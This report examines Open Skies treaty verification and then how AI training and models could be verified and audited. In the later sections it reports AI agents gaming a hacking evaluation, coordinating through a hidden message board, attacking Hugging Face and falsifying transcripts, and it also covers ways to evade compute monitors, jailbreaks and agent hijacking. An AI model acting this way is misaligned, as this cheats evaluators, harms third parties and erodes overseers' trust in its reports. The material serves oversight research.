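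The treaty already covered much of what Russia wanted. It makes the images available only to parties, and American bases in Europe were open to observation like any other territory. Jones quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington only asked its allies to warn it before flights over American bases, so that it could pause sensitive activities. The allies refused to sign extra promises partly because other parties could then demand guarantees beyond the treaty text.

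Russia still had a legitimate concern. A European government could obey the rule on images and still tell American officials what the images showed, as part of NATO's normal exchange of intelligence. The United States would then have kept some of the treaty's benefits without opening its territory. No written promise could have ruled this out, because Russia had no way to check what allies told each other.

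Jones leaves open whether Russia really wanted the guarantees or was trying to divide NATO. Sokov rejects the second explanation and thinks Russia was trying to make the Europeans do more to bring the United States back. Russia set a ten-day deadline over Christmas when a discussion was already scheduled, which fits neither a serious attempt to get the guarantees nor a careful attempt to persuade the Europeans.

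Russia's behaviour in the following months suggests that it mainly wanted the United States to return. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the foreign ministry accused Washington of leaving on a "fictitious pretext" and upsetting the balance of interests between the parties. Russian officials then repeatedly said they could still change course if the United States came back. The government took several months over domestic procedures, although it had completed those for extending the New START treaty within days. But Moscow also said it would not accept any special procedure to ease the United States' return, which made that return less likely.

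Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June 2021, less than two weeks after the United States said it would not rejoin the treaty (Isachenkov, 2021). At a conference of the parties on 20 July, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that "the train has left" (Reif and Bugos, 2021). Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

### Why the treaty lost its two largest members

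Faults in the treaty's design gave both sides grievances. The consensus rule let Georgia stop every regular flight, and the treaty provided no way to fly over disputed land without taking sides. An impartial court might have settled the length of flights over Kaliningrad, but it would not have solved the territorial disputes, because Russia would hardly have accepted a ruling that Abkhazia belonged to Georgia. Still, the parties made more than 1,500 flights under the same rules from 2002 to 2020, most of them without controversy.

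The treaty had few strong defenders in Washington because its technology was outdated. That made it easier for the United States to leave, but did not force it to. Russia had moved to digital cameras and built new aircraft for the treaty, so the equipment could be modernised, and the Europeans still valued the flights.

The general breakdown of relations fits the timing best. Russia stopped applying the treaty on conventional forces in 2007 and annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. As Sokov sees it, in both the INF and Open Skies disputes Washington demanded that Russia admit violations and correct them on American terms, and Russia offered concessions too late. He mainly blames the United States, where several administrations had become less willing to defend arms control at home. He gives too little weight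 to how Russia's conduct in Georgia and Ukraine weakened American support for treaties with Moscow.

Stephen Sestanovich of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in 2020 that the security establishments of the United States and Russia both wanted to escape such limits. His argument is more convincing for treaties that restrict weapons than for Open Skies, which does not. Russia would also hardly have bought special aircraft for a treaty it was planning to leave.

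Bad relations between the United States and Russia only partly explain their withdrawals from Open Skies. In early 2021, within weeks of Russia's announcement that it would leave, the two governments extended New START for five years. New START limited the nuclear weapons that each country feared most, and Biden could extend it without a new Senate vote. Open Skies offered Washington less, and returning to it would probably have required the votes of 67 senators. An agreement between hostile states is therefore more likely to survive if both get something from it that they cannot easily replace, and if continuing it is politically easier than ending it.

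### What is left of the treaty

The treaty still has 32 parties, but the withdrawals of the United States and Russia reduced its area by about 60 percent. Those two countries cover about 27 million square kilometres, and the remaining parties cover about 18.5 million, including Canada and Greenland. BelTA's *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency, quotes a Belarusian diplomat who put the reduction at 80 percent, which is right only if Canada and Greenland are left out.

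The loss was more serious than the area alone suggests. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. NATO members do not fly observation missions over each other, and 28 of the 32 remaining parties now belong to NATO. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. At the end of 2021 the parties had not agreed on the flights for 2022, and Graef counted only eight states with certified aircraft, one of which had stopped flying. Sokov wrote in 2021 that there was little chance the aircraft would fly again.

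He was wrong about that. Germany took part in twelve multinational observation and training flights in 2025 and lent its aircraft to allies and partners, according to a German government report published by the Bundestag. The figure covers only Germany and does not separate treaty missions from training. The OSCC met in April, July and October that year. Bosnia and Herzegovina chaired the parties' fifth review conference in Vienna in October (Karimkhanov, 2025, *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*).

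Bosnia and Herzegovina has become a regular destination. Its defence ministry announced a German flight for 18 to 22 May 2026, with representatives from Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary, according to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz. The Germans would bring an Airbus A319 to Sarajevo and follow the usual procedure for inspecting the sensors and agreeing on the route. The ministry assured citizens there was no reason for alarm. RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* reported plans for a June flight in a Turkish aircraft with British and Slovak participants. With the Romanian flight planned for September, the ministry announced three missions in less than four months.

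Such flights keep crews trained and the procedures in use, which would save time if Russia or the United States ever returned. They also give Bosnia and Herzegovina a part in a European security agreement. But they do not test whether the treaty can still open a hostile country to observation.

Belarus could provide that test, since it is Russia's ally and has stayed in the treaty. It has no observation aircraft of its own and used to rely on Russia's. According to BelTA, it asked Germany and Romania about leasing one, and they answered that the political and military situation made such talks impossible. Their refusal is understandable, because Russia used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine, but it leaves the remaining member whose forces most worry its neighbours with no practical way to observe them in return.

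## Checking AI development through chips, data centres and training records

A large training run needs buildings, electricity and a great many chips, so outsiders can see part of it. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The developer needs:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 145,000 chips

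If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, the site draws about 200 megawatts. A developer that took 200 days would need half as many chips and half the power.

### What satellites and permits reveal

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centres without the owners' help. They start from news reports, company announcements and permits, then buy satellite images of the likely area. They look for rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

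The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. The researchers count the units and fans, estimate each unit's capacity from manufacturers' specifications, and calculate:

Power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. The training run in the example would fill about one and a third of those buildings.

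Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimated a site's power at 200 megawatts, the true figure would probably be between 140 and 280, enough for a 100-day training run of between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival could tell that the site deserved attention, but not whether its owner was keeping to a limit of 5 × 10²⁶. Errors can also be larger, as when Epoch AI misidentified the cooling system at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

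On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest may not be hidden, since the researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. They acknowledge that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. A developer could keep each site below 100 megawatts by dividing the example run among three sites.

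Counting a data centre's cooling fans requires images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, close to the resolution of the Open Skies cameras. An observation aircraft could therefore take suitable images, and could fly below the clouds to do so, but commercial satellites can take them without a treaty.

Permits are harder to replace. American local governments often publish documents listing a site's backup generators and the power of each, but practice elsewhere varies widely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre, so researchers can study Chinese sites too. But if China publishes fewer such documents, it can learn more from outside about American data centres than the United States can about Chinese ones. The two governments could reduce this difference by exchanging the same facts about every large site.

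They would also have to agree on how to interpret the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The Open Skies parties had a similar problem with photographs of test targets, which they solved by using ten inspectors and a formula.

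### Why a picture cannot show what the chips are doing

Even an exact power figure would not show what a data centre is used for. According to Epoch AI, developers may use the same AI data centres to experiment on, train and deploy models. The chips, fans and generators are the same in each case. Thermal images from a drone can help show that a data centre is operating, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders often do not know which company is renting the chips.

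AI chips also do badly on both parts of Vaynman and her co-author's dual-use test. Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because an army and a bank can buy the same chip, install it in the same kind of building and change its use by loading different software. The chips are also widely used, by businesses, universities and armed forces. They therefore fall in the group with the worst prospects for agreement, where the pair placed AI as a whole.

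The largest clusters are a partial exception because few organisations can afford them. Epoch puts the typical cost at $30 billion a gigawatt, so the site in the example would cost about $6 billion. Such clusters are like uranium enrichment plants in that their purpose is unclear from outside, but there are few enough to inspect. Inspecting a cloud data centre would pose a much greater risk to unrelated secrets, however, because it may process the private data of thousands of customers alongside a training run, whereas an enrichment plant handles one material.

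If negotiators write rules that apply to military and civilian work alike, such as a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors do not need to establish a run's purpose. They still need to establish that a run took place and how large it was, which requires evidence from inside the data centre.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency to this task. They divide it into four claims:

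- The declared training and deployment took place as described.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, which inspectors may have to establish by testing finished models.
- Known data centres have done no large undeclared computations.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster of chips.

Baker and colleagues call a computation large if it takes thousands of high-end chips several months. A violator will choose the claim that is hardest to check, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation of three of the claims but only a 20 percent chance of detecting an undeclared cluster, a careful violator would use an undeclared cluster and face a 20 percent chance of detection. A violator could also combine a small breach in a declared data centre with another in an undeclared one.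 Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

### Six layers of evidence

The same report describes six largely independent "layers", or ways of gathering evidence. Each could in principle support all four claims, so using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
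|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and model that each chip used | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough | Designers cannot easily repair flawed chips, and a rival may distrust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis, and the best taps need redesigned hardware | The volume of data is enormous, and encryption can make it unreadable |
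| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether the chips did more work than the operator declared | Small trials in 2026 | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between the accounts of different staff | Could start with little preparation | People may lie convincingly |
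| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans, without the host's cooperation | Already in use | Other states can hardly check it, and some have much less of it |

Chips themselves could give the most precise evidence. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of every job. But such features have often had security flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion.

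A related feature, confidential computing, lets several parties run an agreed program on data that they keep secret from each other. The run in the example would use 145,000 chips, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), versions for AI chips do not yet support jobs that use more than one.

A network tap that reads 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A device there would record the time and the hash of all traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can turn it back into the original. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. This design is easier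 to install than a tap on every server, but it covers only data centres that the inspectors already know about.

The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did. For a group of 20, it would be 18 percent. A government that wanted to break an agreement would pick a small, loyal group and watch it closely, so the real chance could be lower still. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and rewards. They also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

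Vladimir Pasechnik's defection shows the strength and weakness of this approach. One scientist exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had run for years.

### Trials with power sensors in 2026

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts or generating text) and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised it in one of five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

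Kimpson also reports two earlier trials from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari. Their detectors learned from labelled examples of AI training and recognised it with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Detection fell to as little as 43 percent when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways, though Gargiulo and Kulp reversed most of the drop in their trial by adding another test.

These are good results for one chip, but monitoring a data centre would be harder. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the 145,000 chips in the example would produce about 16,500 false alarms an hour. A verifier could investigate fewer of them by responding only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large hidden run would occupy thousands of chips. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million adjustable numbers, and the trial did not include an operator who kept adapting to the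 detector.

The detector's main vulnerability is the recording it learns from, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later fail to flag it. Inspectors can test for this by running some known training and checking for an alarm, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every corrupted recording. Inspectors would need control over the chips while making the recording, just as Open Skies inspectors had to examine a camera before they could certify it.

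Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out if the operator was actively trying to mislead the verifier. On Nvidia A100 chips, the hidden work could be 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, and one deliberately designed schedule could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, the figure fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case. In the example, 0.41 is the work of about 59,000 chips, and 0.059 is the work of about 8,600.

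This pessimistic result is compatible with the successful trial, because catching five known disguises is easier than ruling out every possible one. Power sensors could not enforce a limit on their own, but combined with recomputation they could make a large run difficult to hide.

### Recomputing part of a training run

Training proceeds in steps, and developers regularly save the state of the model, known as a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the code and the next batch of data can repeat the following steps and should arrive at nearly the same next checkpoint. An inspection could use this as follows:

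1. Before training, the developer gives the inspectors hashes of its code and data. The inspectors help to generate the random numbers that set the model's starting state and the order of the data, so the developer cannot choose them to suit a false record.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and sends the inspectors a hash of each one straight away. The files never leave the developer's control.
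3. Later, the inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. The developer loads those checkpoints, the code and the relevant data into a separate cluster that both sides have secured. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room.
5. The cluster confirms that the files match the earlier hashes. It then repeats the training between each pair and compares the result with the developer's second checkpoint.
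6. The inspectors learn only whether each segment passed.

The hashes matter because they prevent the developer from writing a convincing history after learning which segments the inspectors want. Sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose the developer divides the example run into 1,000 segments and the inspectors recompute 30. If 100 of the segments are false, the chance of finding at least one is:

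1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

If inspectors recompute 30 of a training run's 1,000 segments, they have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false segment when 100 are false, but only a 26 percent chance when 10 are false. Recomputing 30 segments takes 3 percent of the original work, which would keep about 4,300 chips busy for 100 days. The chance of detection depends on how many segments the inspectors check and what share is false, not on segment length. If the run were divided into 10,000 shorter segments and the same share were false, checking 30 would give the same chance of detection with about 430 chips, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

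Random samples can easily miss a forged record assembled from parts of different training runs, because it may be false only at the few points where the parts meet. Choi and other researchers, whose work Baker and colleagues build on, therefore suggest checking every segment with tests that need little computation. One test checks that the model's internal numbers never change abruptly, and another checks that each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data, as real models tend to do. These tests have been tried in only a few experiments, and they may not catch a new kind of forgery.

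Training records can be hard to check even when the developer is honest. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to accept small deviations without accepting false results. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own data during training, so the developer can't fix the data's order beforehand. Inspectors would need other checks for this stage.

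Recomputation can show that the declared run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declared work with the time the chips were running:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per hour)

In the example, 145,000 chips ran for 2,400 hours, or 348 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the declared run accounts for all of them. But if the developer secretly got 5 × 10¹⁴ from each chip, the declared run would need only 278 million chip-hours. The other 70 million would be enough for a secret run of about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors can reduce the amount of computing that could be hidden this way by assuming high efficiency, though they would then have to question honest developers whose software is slow.

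### What compute thresholds catch

Most proposed agreements, including those that Daley and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe, apply only above a certain amount of compute. A high threshold exempts nearly everyone. A university with 1,000 of the chips in the example would need about 40 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would need to visit only a few companies, so fewer unrelated secrets would be at risk.

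However, researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, an assumed rate, after three years a developer could match today's 5 × 10²⁶-operation model with about 18,000 of the same chips and 25 megawatts. Better chips would reduce both figures further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that current methods can find a large data centre but may not work for one the size of a single computer rack. Lowering the threshold each year would keep the same abilities covered but would also bring in more and more organisations.

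Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely in this way. They would use inspections to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This aim is more modest than a permanent ban, and a threshold that moves with the largest training runs suits it better.

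Splitting up a training run to avoid declaring it is a more immediate problem, as it was with military exercises. Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a developer carries out six runs of 9 × 10²⁵, each continuing from the model the last one produced. No single run needs declaring, but the final model has taken 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Counting all the operations used to train a model and its predecessors would solve this. The first step of the recomputation check helps identify such runs, because a run that continues from an existing model does not start from the agreed random numbers. But developers below the threshold would also have to keep these records, and a small company that adapted someone else's large model would have to count that model's whole total, so it would need an exemption for minor additions.

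Applying the threshold to the combined total for all the data centres one organisation controls would also catch training runs split among several sites. It would not catch organisations that secretly work together, one reason inspectors would still need witnesses and intelligence.

### Whether hostile states could rely on these checks

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects the idea that AI development can be verified. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with Cold War nuclear weapons and said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This is close to true of present technology. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. But the evidence doesn't show that verification is impossible. In *US-China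 Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, though they acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

Daley's objection that every gain in assurance may expose more secrets is harder to answer, because better AI analysis makes violations easier to detect but also lets a rival learn more from the same logs. If the parties limit that exposure, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand further checks.

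The secured cluster partly solves this problem. Thirty pass-or-fail answers contain 30 bits of information, while a large model takes up trillions, so the inspectors could not carry the model away in their results. But a failed check would bring the problem back, because a "fail" does not show whether the developer cheated or a chip malfunctioned, and the inspectors would ask to see more. When the Soviets refused the X-ray scan at Votkinsk in 1990, the right to open a missile canister kept a similar dispute under control. An AI agreement would also need a second, more intrusive check that both sides had accepted in advance.

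Rivals also have reason to distrust the equipment. A Chinese operator might suspect a hidden transmitter in an American sensor, and an American inspector might suspect a Chinese chip of producing false records. The Soviet military had the same worry about foreign aircraft, which the treaty addressed by letting the observed country supply the plane (the "taxi option"). Baker and colleagues suggest simple sensors built to a common design, with both sides watching the manufacture and taking random samples apart. This could work for a power meter but would be much harder for an advanced chip, which is a reason to prefer checks that do not depend on the operator's own hardware.

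The most serious gap is probably undeclared clusters, since inspectors cannot use sensors or recomputation at a site they do not know exists. Early nuclear inspections repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Inspectors could track random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, which would work best for chips made after an agreement. Millions of older chips are already in use, and their owners would have to account for them retrospectively. States would rely heavily on their own intelligence services for these older chips.

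Engineers have started to build complete systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports that the firm is developing a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. This is a builder's own account, and both projects are far smaller than the example. Independent attackers are still a better test than a designer's own list of disguises.

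According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Talks between the American and Chinese governments have been less ambitious. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the two sides planned to discuss warning each other of safety problems and sharing ways to test advanced systems. Neither measure would require either government to open its data centres to the other.

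## Checking AI models, their use and their incidents

Inspectors who count chips and recompute training steps can establish how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in skills such as breaking into computers, because their developers used different data and tuned them differently afterwards. Inspectors learn even less from hardware about how a model is used. Before releasing a finished model, a developer can use it inside the company for months to write code, run experiments or help train its successor.

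Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the model shortly before release does not close this gap. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says some of the worst risks arise earlier, during internal use. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. And while a test can show that a model is able to break into a practice server, it cannot show that the model is unable to, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded.

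### Tests by a rival company and by allied governments

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. According to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025), the companies wanted to find blind spots in their own testing.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, but both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI checked whether the Claude models followed higher-priority instructions when a user tried to override them, resisted prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, invented facts or schemed. Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness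 to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight.

The Claude models were good at following the right instructions but resisted hostile prompts less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

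The 70 percent figure shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. A model that often declines to answer is less useful but misleads fewer people, and the two companies had not agreed on how to weigh these two effects. Each also knew its own models much better than its rival's, so OpenAI warned against exact comparisons. Neither examined the other's unreleased models, training data or internal procedures. Still, no other AI arrangement has come closer to mutual auditing, because each rival checked the other on terms that both had accepted.

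Government institutes had started earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and used publicly known methods to get past its built-in safeguards in most cases.

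The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's engineers found two security flaws that they first thought were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could access and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

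The British institute received unreleased prototypes, including some with safeguards removed, and tested whether they would help with biological misuse. Its staff met with OpenAI staff every week and sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

These results are good evidence that outsiders find problems a developer has missed, although OpenAI chose which examples to publish. We can learn little from them about relations between hostile states, because the United States and Britain are close allies. The tests are also voluntary, and Anthropic kept one of its models from British testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testing can also cause incidents. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended limits of the test during evaluations by two outside partners.

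### Auditing use inside the company

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried a broader kind of check in February and March 2026. It asked whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the text in which those models reason before answering. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI.

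METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could remove information about themselves, and any of them could have left the exercise without METR telling the public. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

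METR (2026) was blunter in a review, published in May 2026, of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automating AI research. It found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion, objecting among other things that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Outside auditors can therefore contradict a company in public, provided the company has agreed to let them.

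### The audit after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used this message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

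OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later asked METR and Redwood Research, both research nonprofits, to investigate. Their three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six in total, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

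The first set of about 285 transcripts contained agents that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board. The second method is better for an audit because outsiders can understand the rule and judge what it would miss. The researchers also drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. If an auditor traces all 100 of such a sample, the chance of that happening with 3 percent of the messages untraceable is only:

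0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

Such a check can expose missing transcripts, but both sets of records came from OpenAI. The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of those examined contained false entries, all of them small and easy to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had administrator rights on a system that ran the package store. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the messages but could not rule it out. After an incident like this, auditors have to consider that either the company or the AI may have tampered with the evidence.

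The amount of material was another problem. For three people to read all 70,000 messages and files in six days, each would have had to read almost 3,900 a day. At ten seconds each, that would take about eleven hours daily, not counting the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that they noticed only later, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them deliberately.

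OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation. The researchers could not run the main model involved, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. They could describe the broad terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted such researchers to have the access and editorial independence of American air-crash investigators, by law if necessary. METR itself has since asked for much more access, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

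The audit still established a good deal in six days, including how many agents there were and how they had organised themselves. But it could not show whether OpenAI had fixed the cause, which is what a rival would most want to know.

### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

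In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

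On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a narrow task. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

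| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February–March | Best internal models and confidential information | No company approval of the report, but companies could redact facts about themselves or withdraw silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts and interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
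| METR at Anthropic, from October | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential details can be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
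| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, tests and documents | No public results on models used only internally |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

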